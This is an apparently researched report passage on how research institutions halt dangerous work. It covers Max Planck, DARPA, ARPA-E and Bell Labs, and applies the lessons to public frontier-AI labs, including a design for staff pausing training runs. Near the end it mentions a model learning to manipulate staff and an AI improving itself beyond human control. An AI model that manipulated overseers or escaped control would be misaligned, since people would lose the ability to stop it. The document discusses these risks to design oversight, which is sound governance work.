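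The Senate, which sits above the institutes, needs a two-thirds majority to found or close an institute or an independent department, so just over a third of the voters can block a closure. The Senate can remove a director, but it is not supposed to do so if the relevant section of the Scientific Council objects, and most members of the sections are directors. Scientists whose directorship the Senate does not renew keep the right to do independent research. The president chairs both the Senate and the Executive Committee.

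### Closing a department when its director retires

The Harnack principle also makes a director's retirement a natural time to end a department, because a department set up for one scientist loses much of its purpose when that scientist retires. The Senate can appoint a successor, possibly in another field, or close the department. Supporters of the work then have to persuade the society to appoint somebody who will continue it, whereas before the retirement opponents would have needed a two-thirds majority to end it.

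The usual example is an institute at Starnberg, near Munich. The society founded it in 1970 for Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist and philosopher who had worked on Germany's wartime uranium research. It studied how science and technology were changing the conditions of life, including the danger of nuclear war. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas joined as a second director in 1971. When Weizsäcker retired in 1980, the society closed his part of the institute. Habermas led the rest until he resigned in 1981, and the society closed that too.

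The society could close the institute without proving that its research had failed or hurt anyone. However, the institute was politically controversial, so the retirement may only have given the society an occasion to end work some members already disliked. The research was also about the dangers of technology and was not itself dangerous.

Retirement removes the founder from the decision, which should help if people escalate their commitment to projects they chose themselves. But it comes too late for a safety halt. A scientist who becomes a director at 45 and retires at 67 runs the department for 22 years, so if a hazard appears in the third year, the same director will be in charge for another 19. ARPA's programme managers, by contrast, leave after only a few years.

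### The 2010 rules on dangerous research

The Max Planck Society's Senate adopted rules on research freedom and research risks on 13 March 2010, according to the Society's *Science guided by ethics*. The rules apply to everyone at the institutes, including doctoral students and guests, and cite the Kaiser Wilhelm Society's research for the Nazi regime as a reason to guard against misuse.

The scientists in charge of a project have to consider its risks before it begins. If it could endanger people or the environment, they should document the risks and tell the ethics committee or the responsible vice president before starting. Other scientists on the project who have ethical reservations should raise them with the scientists in charge. If necessary, they can then go to the head of department, the institute's managing director and, in extraordinary cases, the society's management.

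That is a long route for a warning, and it may pass through the director. But the rules also let any researcher involved in a project bypass this route by asking the ethics committee to examine the project. Any employee or doctoral student with a justified interest can do the same under the society's whistleblower protections.

The Scientific Council elects the committee's three permanent members from different sections for three-year terms. The chair of the relevant section joins them for each case, and they can add up to two voting experts. They can examine a project that is already running, question staff and the director, and recommend that it not go ahead. If their vote is tied, the chair decides.

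The Max Planck Society's committees that review risky research cannot forbid it. If research breaks the law, the president or the institute's director must act. If it is lawful but dangerous, the director may have the final say, because directors have no scientific superior inside their institute. The society justifies self-regulation partly by citing the German constitution, which allows limits on research only to protect other constitutional values. A committee that imposed a ban might therefore face a legal challenge.

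Under the rules, research meant to counter a danger may also be acceptable if other people are doing risky research carelessly or for harmful purposes. The Manhattan Project's leaders would have recognised this reasoning. A director who wanted to continue a project could easily use it, and the committee would have to judge whether the rival was real.

It is hard to tell how often the committee has advised against a project. The committee must report regularly to the Scientific Council, but the rules do not require it to publish its recommendations. A scientist who dropped a plan after talking to the committee would also leave little record.

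The society also has an Ethics Council, which reviews new guidelines and techniques, including AI (Max Planck Society, 2024). In November 2024 the Senate adopted *Verantwortungsvolle Erforschung und Entwicklung von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2024), the society's guidance for its scientists on AI research.

### Primate research in Tübingen

The society's dispute with Nikos Logothetis is unusually well documented, though it concerned harm to animals rather than people. Logothetis, a neuroscientist, was a director at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen and recorded brain activity in macaques. In September 2014 animal-rights activists began a campaign against his laboratory, using images of its monkeys. The Max Planck Society (2015) said the images were selectively edited and partly out of context. Logothetis and his family received death threats. In the spring of 2015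 he announced he would finish the primate experiments already approved and then work only with rodents.

None of Logothetis's superiors ordered this. In an open letter, the Max Planck Society said it had advised him against the decision, which also affected the work of junior scientists in his department. But according to Research Professional News, he cited a lack of support from his institution as one reason in a letter that Science reported at the time. Logothetis (2018) later disputed the president's claim that he had had the society's full support.

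Even if the society backed him less firmly than it said, he was legally free to continue and chose to stop. The halt supports the view that outside pressure can matter more than formal powers. It affected only one laboratory, since the society said it would keep funding primate research.

In February 2018 Logothetis received a penalty order, which in Germany is a punishment issued in writing without a trial. The case concerned whether he should have put down three sick animals sooner, and he appealed. According to a statement by the Max Planck Society, its Executive Committee obtained an assurance that he would neither do animal research nor tell his staff to do it until the case was over, and took away some of his management functions. "Should we have ignored a penalty order?" the president, Martin Stratmann, asked in the Society's *Confidence in us must never be called into doubt*. He argued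 that animal experiments were possible only if the public had great confidence in the organisation responsible for them.

Many neuroscientists thought the society had abandoned one of its directors. The *Open Letter Regarding the Max Planck Society’s Actions Against MPI-BC Director* (2018) from Speaking of Research, which defends the use of animals in science, called the measures alarming. The Federation of European Neuroscience Societies and the US-based Society for Neuroscience jointly called his treatment unfair (FENS (2018)), although they later acknowledged the Max Planck Society's detailed reply and its support for primate research.

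On 19 December 2018, less than three weeks before hearings were due to begin, the court announced that it would drop the case in return for a payment. It cited a new expert report that the defence had commissioned, according to Proto Thema's *Greek director at Max Planck Institute Nikos Logothetis acquitted*. The court ended the case without a verdict, so the word "acquitted" in the headline is wrong. Two weeks later the Max Planck Society restored Logothetis's full management functions, according to its *Statement of the MPG on the discontinuation of proceedings against Nikos Logothetis* (2019). He later moved to China, and Speaking of Research's *World renowned neuroscientist and animal researcher, Nikos Logothetis, moves to China* (2020) blamed the society's decisions for the loss.

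Stratmann thought the animal work should stop until the court had dealt with the charge, while his critics thought an unproven charge was no reason to stop it. The Executive Committee's restriction is evidence that a committee can quickly limit the work of even a very protected director. But the committee acted after a legal order, more than three years after the activists' campaign had begun. The episode is weak evidence of whether it would have acted on a warning from inside the laboratory.

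### Complaints against directors

Junior researchers have much less protection than Logothetis had. They often work on short contracts, and some foreign researchers can stay in Germany only while they have one.

Two directors lost their posts after complaints from staff. Tania Singer, a neuroscientist in Leipzig, resigned as a director in December 2018 after colleagues accused her of bullying. She disputed many of the accusations. In October 2021 the society removed the archaeologist Nicole Boivin as a director in Jena after an investigation into bullying and scientific misconduct, which she denied. A Berlin court soon restored her to the post while she contested the decision, but she lost it again in 2022. The society was evidently willing to remove a director, but Boivin's case suggests that a removal can be hard to sustain.

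A survey the society commissioned in 2019 found that nearly one in five respondents had experienced bullying. The society responded with a code of conduct and a central unit for internal investigations. In March 2025 the broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) and the magazine Der Spiegel published a joint investigation in which they questioned whether these measures worked. According to DW's *Uncovered* (2025), reporters interviewed more than 30 scientists, over half of whom said that senior staff, often directors, had mistreated them or others. Many said they had not reported it for fear of the consequences.

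One former doctoral researcher told the reporters that he sent a complaint to the new unit in 2022, and that the unit said it would forward his report to the managing director of his own institute. He said that when he asked it not to, it closed the case. The society declined to discuss individual cases but said it gives people who report misconduct anonymity and confidentiality. DW also quoted a 2024 report by Germany's Federal Court of Audit, which criticised the society for lacking a proper supervisory body and concluded that "the president supervises his own actions."

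The society took Der Spiegel to court and won. According to the Max Planck Society's *Court dismisses SPIEGEL's appeal* (2026), judges in Munich found that the magazine had made false factual claims about two complaints. One researcher had not agreed to a formal investigation, and another had contacted the society's outside law firm without describing the incidents or naming his institute. Der Spiegel corrected its article and accepted the ruling in January 2026. The judgment undermines the magazine's criticism of the complaints system, but it does not settle whether directors mistreated the scientists who spoke to reporters. A person who is too frightened to give names or details still cannot get an investigation.

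The society had refused to give the reporters figures on complaints. A year later, in answer to questions from the Left party, the German government published some in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ombudswesen und Umgang mit Beschwerden zu Machtmissbrauch und anderem Fehlverhalten* (2026). Over five years the central unit received an average of 41.6 reports a year, about a third of them involving senior staff. It investigated about a quarter of all reports, or roughly ten a year. A fifth of those investigations, roughly two a year, led to measures ranging from coaching to dismissal.

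These numbers look small beside the survey results. The society had over 23,000 staff at about that time, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorgänge bei der Max-Planck-Gesellschaft*, so nearly one in five of them would be more than 4,000 people. The unit received fewer than eight reports of bullying or discrimination a year, and eleven about how managers treated their staff. The comparison is rough, because respondents may not have been typical and institutes settle some disputes themselves. Still, given the size of the gap, most people who feel bullied probably never contact the unit.

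If the unit finds enough evidence against a senior member of staff, the case goes to a panel of three: an outside chair qualified to be a judge, a scientist from the relevant section, and an outside researcher in the same field. The panel, on which outsiders have a majority, judges the facts. The society's leaders, through the Executive Committee, then decide on any penalty.

The society's postdoctoral researchers called for reforms in August 2025 in *PostdocNet's Statement on Power Abuse at Max Planck*. In its answer the following March, the government said that the society was continually revising its procedures, but did not identify any change made in response to the investigation.

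### What complaints about bullying reveal about warnings

Complaints about a director's conduct concern the treatment of staff, not the dangers of an experiment. A director may treat staff badly but handle viruses carefully, or the reverse. The complaints therefore cannot show how often Max Planck institutes do dangerous research or how often anyone stops it. The government's figures have no category for dangerous research either, partly because the legislators did not ask for one.

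The complaints are better evidence of whether staff dare to give a director unwelcome news. A doctoral student who keeps quiet about bullying for fear of losing a contract might keep quiet about an unsafe experiment for the same reason. Reporting a danger could be easier than reporting bullying, because the student can point to a measurement and need not accuse anyone of misconduct. It could also be harder, because the director usually knows more about the experiment and the student's thesis may depend on finishing it.

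The two problems also need different procedures. The society normally allows six months for a preliminary inquiry into misconduct, which is far too long if an experiment may soon hurt someone. Its statutes let staff take an important scientific disagreement with their director to the relevant section and attach a dissenting opinion to the institute's annual report. Unlike the American procedure for differing professional opinions, the statutes do not give anyone the power to stop the work during the dispute.

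## ARPA and Bell Laboratories: ending projects as routine management

Unlike Max Planck directors, managers at DARPA leave after a few years, and their programmes usually end soon afterwards. DARPA's staff pride themselves on dropping work that is going badly. AT&T's privately owned Bell Laboratories also dropped large projects without much fuss. But both organisations mostly stopped work that they thought was failing. When a DARPA project was halted after people objected that it was dangerous or wrong, it was usually people outside the agency who stopped it.

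### How the ARPA model works

Several American agencies have copied DARPA, including ARPA-E for energy and ARPA-H for health. Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, describe the method, which works roughly like this:

1. The agency hires a manager from a university, a company or another part of government for three to five years.
2. The manager talks to researchers and designs a programme with a measurable goal. At ARPA-E this can take 18 months of a three-year term. One of its programmes, on storing electricity, considered only ideas that might bring the cost down to $100 per kilowatt-hour.
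3. The manager presents the programme to the agency's leaders, who approve it or ask for more work.
4. The manager chooses the research teams. ARPA-E asks outside experts to review proposals, but its managers often pick projects that the experts scored poorly.
5. Each team agrees milestones with the agency and reports on its progress every quarter.
6. If the work goes badly, the manager can change the milestones, the timetable or the budget, or recommend ending the project.

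DARPA managed projects less closely in the 1960s and 1990s, when it tended to fund people it trusted. George Heilmeier, the director from 1975 to 1977, and Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, relied much more on "go/no-go" reviews, at which a project had to meet its milestones or end.

Whole programmes at DARPA end by default. In an account of its own culture, DARPA (2016) said that every programme has a fixed lifespan and that nothing happens unless a manager is passionate about it. A line of research that no incoming manager wants therefore closes without anyone having to argue against it.

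### Heilmeier's questions

The agency still judges proposals by eight questions that Heilmeier wrote. According to DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, proposers must explain without jargon what they are trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about their approach, who cares, what the risks are, how much it will cost, how long it will take, and what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success. The exams matter most for halting projects because they define failure before anyone spends money on the work.

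The Heilmeier question about risks could cover danger to other people, but a manager need not read it that way. ARPA-H once addressed this danger explicitly in *The hidden questions behind the Heilmeier Questions* (2023), a guide for people proposing programmes. Its tenth question was about how others might misperceive or misuse the work. Candidates had to consider whether "bad actors" could exploit the results, and whether a second use of the technology might be devastating.

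University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024) still included the misuse question in July 2024, but the question had gone by August 2026. ARPA-H's *The Hidden Questions Behind The Heilmeier Questions* (2026) describes risks as the main reasons a programme might fail to achieve its objectives, and says candidates should spend 99% of their first one-page proposal on the four questions that come before risk. A question about equal access was also dropped, so the agency may simply have gone back to Heilmeier's original eight. ARPA-H may also check for misuse at another stage, but a candidate can now answer every question on the list without considering who might get hurt.

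### How often ARPA-E ends a project

Outsiders have rarely seen DARPA's internal records, so the best evidence on how often this model ends projects comes from ARPA-E. Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used the agency's own data to study how its staff abandoned, shrank or extended projects. They found that staff changed projects frequently, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce results in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size. Managers may have correctly identified the weak projects, or the cuts may have disrupted the work.

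ARPA-E rarely ended projects early, although the National Academies note that the law requires its managers to recommend ending projects that fall short. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 National Academies review for which Goldstein and Kearney analysed the data, counts 25 early endings among 440 projects, or about 6%. Elsewhere it gives the number of completed projects as 234, which would make the share nearer 11%. On average, managers added half a year to a project's timeline and $0.2 million to its budget, compared with an average award of $2.3 million.

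Every quarter, managers rated each project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed a critical milestone and might not recover.

| Rating this quarter | Share of all quarters | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 7% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 38% | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 55% | 1% | 21% | 78% |

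A project rated red had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row. About 39% of projects were rated red at least once. Of the 25 projects that ended early, 22 were rated red when they ended. ARPA-E therefore ended between one in eight and one in four of the projects that had been in serious trouble, depending on which project total is right.

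Giving a struggling team another chance is often sensible. Goldstein and Kearney argue that an agency can take more risks at the start if it manages projects actively afterwards. ARPA-E takes such risks, and about half its projects would not have been funded if it had chosen them by review score alone. This approach works well when only money is at risk, but a project that could hurt people might do so before its first quarterly review.

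The ARPA-E figures cannot show whether managers ever stopped a project because it was dangerous, since managers did not rate danger. They rated technical progress, cost, schedule and, from 2015, progress towards the market. The three projects that ended early without a red rating may have had some other problem, but there is no sign that it was safety.

### A rocket fuel that exploded

DARPA dropped one project partly over safety. Its Airborne Launch Assist Space Access programme (ALASA) aimed to put small satellites into orbit cheaply with a rocket launched from under an F-15 fighter. The rocket was to burn a new mixture of nitrous oxide and acetylene, which needs no separate oxidiser. Two ground tests in 2015 ended in explosions, and the fuel proved too volatile for a piloted aircraft to carry (Defense One, 2015). Brad Tousley, who supervised the programme, said its performance was "still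 great" but that the safety problem had to be solved.

Boeing, the contractor, was more confident and told SpaceNews that it had shown how to mix, store and transfer the fuel safely. Pam Melroy, a deputy office director at DARPA, wondered whether the fuel might suit a rocket launched from the ground. By November 2015 the agency had run four small-scale tests of the engine, and DARPA's *Airborne Launch Assist Space Access* calls the results "anomalous". DARPA stopped developing the rocket at the end of that year.

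In its 2016 account, DARPA mainly described the programme as unlikely to reach its goal, and added that private companies were making launches cheaper anyway. The reasons for the halt were therefore as much technical as they were about safety. A fuel that explodes on the test stand is a bad fuel as well as a danger to a pilot, and the same tests revealed both problems. It would be harder for a manager to halt a project that worked well but endangered someone else.

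### Three programmes that outsiders ended

In 1961 ARPA began Project AGILE, a programme of research on fighting guerrillas, and set up a test centre in Saigon with the South Vietnamese. Its staff tested rifles and other equipment and, from August, chemicals that stripped the leaves from forests and killed crops. President Kennedy approved wider use of the chemicals in November, and from 1962 the Air Force ran the spraying, which eventually covered millions of acres.

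In April 1970 the Defense Department suspended use of Agent Orange, the most widely used of these chemicals, after a government-commissioned study found that one of its ingredients caused birth defects in laboratory animals. ARPA did not make this decision. It no longer controlled the spraying by then, because an agency that hands its successful inventions to the armed forces also gives up the power to stop their use.

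AGILE itself wound down in the early 1970s as American troops left Vietnam. Congress had also begun to insist that military research have a "direct and apparent relationship" to a military function, as Azoulay and colleagues recount. The withdrawal probably mattered more, since most of AGILE was plainly military. Neither the withdrawal nor Congress's requirement had much to do with the harm the chemicals caused.

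In 2003 politicians ended two more DARPA programmes within a few months. One of them, the Policy Analysis Market, would have let people trade contracts on political events in the Middle East, on the theory that market prices combine scattered information better than a panel of experts. On 28 July Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a way to bet on terrorism and assassination, partly because of examples on its website. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading had begun.

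Robin Hanson, an economist who had helped design the market, later compared press reports about it and found that the better-informed ones were more favourable. He was not neutral, but nobody could have examined the objections to the market properly in a day. The organisers might have answered some of those objections by removing the examples.

Congress took longer to stop Total Information Awareness, a plan to find terrorists by searching very large databases. Critics were even more suspicious of the project because its head was John Poindexter, a former national security adviser whose convictions over the Iran–Contra affair had been overturned on appeal. DARPA's managers knew about the privacy problem, since they were funding research on protecting personal data within the system. They continued the project anyway, and in May 2003 renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness. Congress first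 restricted its use against Americans and then, in September, cut off funding for Poindexter's office, after he had already resigned.

Parts of the programme survived. Congress let DARPA keep a few projects, including automatic translation, and allowed intelligence agencies to use some of the tools against foreign targets. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that the software connecting the system's components, and tools to help analysts anticipate attacks, had moved under new names to an intelligence research office called the Advanced Research and Development Activity. That office was later absorbed into IARPA, the intelligence agencies' version of DARPA. The halt thus moved some of the work out of public view and, by Harris's account, ended the research on protecting privacy, which might have answered the critics.

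Tether directed DARPA throughout this dispute. His go/no-go reviews did not help, because a system can meet every milestone even if many people think the government should not build it.

### Bell Laboratories and Multics

Managers at Bell Laboratories could usually stop a project without involving politicians. In the mid-1960s Bell joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and General Electric in developing Multics, an operating system that would let many people share one large computer. By 1969 the system was late and expensive, and Bell withdrew that spring. ARPA had a reputation for ending failing projects, but it kept paying for MIT's share. Multics eventually worked, and the last installation ran until 2000.

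Neither was clearly wrong. Bell researchers Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie used what they had learned from Multics to create Unix, a simpler system that became far more influential. Management had refused to buy a large computer for this kind of work, so Thompson began on a small one that hardly anyone was using.

Leaving Multics was fairly painless for Bell Labs because its researchers' salaries did not depend on the project. AT&T provided steady funding, and Bell could move people to other problems when it stopped a project for technical reasons, as it did with Multics.

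### John Pierce and speech recognition

The same freedom allowed Bell to stop work that it should have continued. In October 1969 John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell, published a letter called "Whither Speech Recognition?" He argued that machines would not recognise ordinary speech well without something like a human listener's understanding of language. He also complained that researchers seldom did careful experiments, and compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. Bell largely stopped its research on speech recognition.

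Pierce left in 1971, and the work resumed under James Flanagan, who led acoustics research. Bell later helped develop the statistical methods that made speech recognition practical, and by 1992 AT&T was using it to handle telephone calls. Most specialists now think the halt was a mistake. Some still defend Pierce's criticism of poor experiments, and progress sped up after research groups began testing their systems on the same recordings.

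One person with authority had stopped a sound project, and it stayed stopped until that person left. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, a reasonably good reviewer working alone rejects sound projects more often than a majority of three does. A board might have asked for better experiments and kept some of the research going.

The damage was limited because other organisations did not have to follow Bell. ARPA began a five-year speech programme in 1971, and by 1976 a system at Carnegie Mellon University could recognise about 1,000 words. ARPA then also dropped the subject for some years. Several independent funders protect well against a leader who wrongly halts useful work. If speech recognition had been dangerous, however, the presence of other funders would have meant that Pierce's halt achieved very little.

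### Jan Hendrik Schön's results

By the late 1990s Bell Laboratories belonged to Lucent Technologies, which AT&T had spun off. Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist there, reported a series of astonishing results, including transistors made from single molecules. In 2001 he co-authored a new paper about every eight days. Other laboratories could not reproduce the work, but many physicists assumed that those laboratories lacked his skill or samples.

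Eugenie Samuel Reich's book *Plastic Fantastic* describes how some of Schön's colleagues raised doubts with managers in 2001. The managers asked Schön about them and largely accepted his answers. In the spring of 2002, people at Bell noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments were identical, even in their random noise, and physicists elsewhere heard about it. Lydia Sohn of Princeton and Paul McEuen of Cornell found more duplicates and alerted Bell and the journals. Bell then asked five outside scientists, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford, to investigate.

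The committee's report that September found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Schön had kept no proper laboratory notebooks and had deleted most of his raw data. Bell dismissed him. The committee cleared his co-authors of misconduct. It also asked whether Bertram Batlogg, the senior scientist among them, had been critical enough, but did not settle the question.

Doubts about Schön's faked data reached managers, but they relied on him to resolve them when they could have asked for the raw data or had someone else repeat a measurement. A warning about a physical hazard could fail in the same way. Lucent was in deep financial trouble, and Schön's results were some of its best publicity, which may have made it harder to press him. Once outsiders knew, Bell acted within weeks and published the committee's findings.

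### Turnover, milestones and secure money

DARPA argues that replacing managers often makes projects easier to stop, because new managers have no loyalty to old programmes and feel free to cut them. There is little sign of this at ARPA-E, where about 70% of projects changed manager at least once. The National Academies found that these projects were neither more nor less likely to end early than the others, after allowing for the type of organisation, the size of the award and the planned length. This is a weak test, because few projects ended early and those that did had less time to change managers. A second review by the National Academies, now in progress, should have more cases to study.

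Short terms also mean that managers lose a larger share of their time when they pause their own work. An ARPA-E manager who takes 18 months to design a programme has 18 months left to run it, and a three-month safety halt would use up a sixth of that. Newcomers may also know less about past accidents. DARPA's staff see some advantage in hiring people who are unaware of old failures, because an idea that once failed may now be possible. That is a good reason to retry an old aircraft design, but managers still need to know what caused past accidents, such as a fuel explosion.

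Milestones also make it easier to stop a project, because they define failure in advance. But ARPA-E added or deleted milestones in at least 45% of its projects, so they are less firm than they sound, and they cover only what somebody thought to write down. An agency could set one for safety, such as stopping work after a second explosion, and a manager who wanted to continue would then have to justify the decision. DARPA also tries to protect the reputations of people whose projects fail. It named Chris Schulz its programme manager of the year for 2011 although both test flights of his hypersonic glider had ended early.

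Secure funding can make it easier or harder to stop a project. ARPA-E sets aside the full cost of each project at the start, often for three years, because Congress could eliminate the agency's budget in any year. This protects good projects from annual budget fights but removes a regular occasion to reconsider bad ones. Insecure funding is not a much better way to identify bad projects. GAO found in 2018 that when the Department of Energy reviewed its funding against a new administration's priorities, the uncertainty delayed ARPA-E projects and caused staffing problems.

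Job security can make a project easier to stop, while secure project funding can keep a weak one going. Young drug companies with plenty of cash kept weak drugs in trials, but Bell's programmers could leave Multics because AT&T went on paying them. DARPA's managers expect to leave within a few years anyway, so stopping a project need not end their careers. The contractors' researchers have more to lose. They may be the first to notice a danger, but reporting it could end the contract that pays them.

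## What the record implies for a government laboratory building frontier AI

Private companies build almost all frontier AI, so no public laboratory has yet had to decide whether to halt a dangerous model. Two public programmes could face that decision within a few years: the American Genesis Mission and the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. Neither appears to have published a rule on who may halt dangerous AI work or on what grounds.

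### The Genesis Mission and EFAI

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and made the Secretary of Energy responsible for it. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and data. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, the Department's Under Secretary for Science, directs the mission.

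The mission mostly uses AI for research in other fields, though the Department also started an open-models initiative in August 2026. If one of its projects looked dangerous, the usual powers at a national laboratory would presumably apply, so the laboratory's director, Gil or the Secretary could stop it. But nobody designed those powers for AI models. Stop-work authority covers tasks that might injure someone, and the Safety Board oversees only nuclear weapons sites.

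Genesis has many projects, so its managers should find it fairly easy to end one. They would lose some of that advantage if Genesis took the money for the laboratories' other research. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting funds this way, according to Zhang.

EFAI is closer to a frontier laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland will pool public computing capacity and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be a non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years.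 The member states have not yet settled what each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*.

EFAI already has an advisory committee, which includes Piotr Sankowski, head of a Polish AI institute, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). If the committee only advises, as its name suggests, the founders still have to decide who can stop a training run, the weeks or months in which computers build a model from data. They can decide this more easily now than when the laboratory has a half-trained model and a deadline.

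The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, has advised the founders of what seems to be an earlier version of the project. Its *Frontier AI initiative* recommends "agile governance" and a move away from decisions by consensus. A consensus rule would let any of the seven states block a training run from starting, or block a decision to stop one. Majority voting would make it easier both to start a run and to stop it. The founders could instead require broad agreement to start a run and let a minority stop it.

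CFG also expects a public non-profit to shield researchers from the commercial and geopolitical pressure to "release or perish". It may well reduce the commercial pressure. But the governments want the laboratory partly to rely less on American and Chinese companies, and a long safety halt would frustrate that aim.

An earlier American proposal was more openly about winning a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at all mental work. A director who accepted that mission would find it hard to recommend a halt on principle.

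The government would not have to buy the AI companies to run such a programme. Hastings-Woodhouse, whose 2025 design for a government project is the most detailed available on halting, suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government compel companies to accept contracts and direct computing resources to the project. She notes that people dispute whether this would work. If it did, the companies could stay privately owned while officials decided which models anyone could train.

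### How private companies have handled halts and dissent

Anthropic, a leading AI company, recently delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, and alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers intend.) Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

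*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, only 5 to 7% of its length. One likely reason is that staff can keep improving their methods through smaller-scale research. The Los Alamos stand-down of 2004 had a similar gap.

The delay shows that a company can postpone a major project without an accident or a government order. It is weaker evidence about whether a company would halt a project already under way, because this one had not yet started. Stopping a training run halfway through, when a promising model seemed close, would be a harder test for its managers.

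OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge a dispute over dissent. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

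Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides could be partly right, since an employee can raise a sound concern and still break a confidentiality rule. The dispute would be harder to settle in a government project, where much of the work would be classified and the same conversation might be a crime. A list of outsiders with whom staff may lawfully discuss dangers would help, as long as the project wrote it in advance.

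### How the Hastings-Woodhouse design would stop a run

Hastings-Woodhouse took no position on whether the government should centralise AI development. She interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance, then described what a centralised project would need. Her procedure for halting a run would work roughly like this:

1. Technical teams report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They also report whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, or when a model shows a capability on a list drawn up beforehand.
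2. Any member of the technical staff who suspects extreme and imminent danger can halt a training run. They tell one designated colleague, who carries out the instruction.
3. Within about an hour, the person who called the halt explains it to the compliance and risk teams. If the threat seems credible, the report reaches the board and a senior official a few hours later.
4. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people. The board has the final say.
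5. Before training resumes, the staff must give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. A supermajority of the board must accept it.

A model would need the board's approval even if nobody had raised an alarm. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints: before pretraining, after it, before staff use the model inside the project, and before they give it access to more systems, data or computing power. At each one, the project would stop unless a supermajority voted to continue.

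Under the proposal, Congress would create the board by law, and technical experts from outside the military would sit on it. The president could order an immediate halt without the board, but the proposal does not include a power to move a model past a checkpoint without it. This reverses the 1950 arrangement, under which Truman could overrule the General Advisory Committee.

### False alarms and sabotage

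Giving every technician the power to pause a run reduces the number of people a warning must pass through before someone can act on it. The technician would instruct a designated colleague, who would carry out the pause without judging it and would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president's order to stop a run would go through the same colleague, because the data centre would have no outside connection that allowed a remote shutdown.

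Letting many people halt a training run could cause frequent false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people have this power and each halts a run by mistake once every ten years. The project would have about 50 false alarms a year. Hour-long halts would take up 50 hours, or 0.6% of the year, but week-long halts would leave almost no time for training. The power is therefore practical only if someone can quickly recognise and dismiss a false alarm.

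Hastings-Woodhouse also considers staff who might sabotage the project while pretending to be worried about safety. One remedy would be to let staff only request a pause, which the compliance or risk team would quickly review. But she notes that some researchers think an AI system could improve itself beyond human control within hours or minutes. Nobody can yet rule this out, so she regards letting any staff member pause the project immediately as the most cautious policy. To limit sabotage, she relies on requiring senior approval for pauses longer than an hour.

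If a senior manager must approve each extension of a pause, training apparently resumes when the manager refuses or cannot decide. But the design also requires a safety case and a board vote before training resumes, and it is unclear when this requirement replaces the first rule.

One solution would be to keep a run stopped until the risk team finds a specific, documented mistake in the alarm or the board votes to restart the run. Stops caused by honest errors would still end quickly, and a manager could not restart the run just out of impatience. A saboteur could abuse the rule, but would have to give a name and a reason each time.

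Technicians also have to be willing to use their power to stop work. The seven people watching Louis Slotin in 1946 could see the screwdriver, and nobody stopped him. Hastings-Woodhouse points to airlines, which train junior crew to challenge a captain, and to Toyota, where anyone on the production line can stop it by pulling a cord. Toyota's workers often practice this because minor defects are common. An AI project might need drills to give its staff similar practice.

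### Supermajorities and empty seats

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board that would borrow its membership rules from the five-seat Safety Board. If each member approves 30% of dangerous models and 80% of sound ones, as in the earlier examples, requiring four votes to continue would lead the board to approve about 3% of dangerous models and 74% of sound ones at a single checkpoint. With a simple majority of three, it would approve 16% of dangerous models and 94% of sound ones.

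A cautious voting rule blocks more sound models as checkpoints are added. If the members judged every model afresh at each checkpoint, only about 30% of sound models would pass all four at the first attempt under the four-vote rule, compared with 79% under majority voting. After four checkpoints, majority voting would let through fewer than one dangerous model in a thousand.

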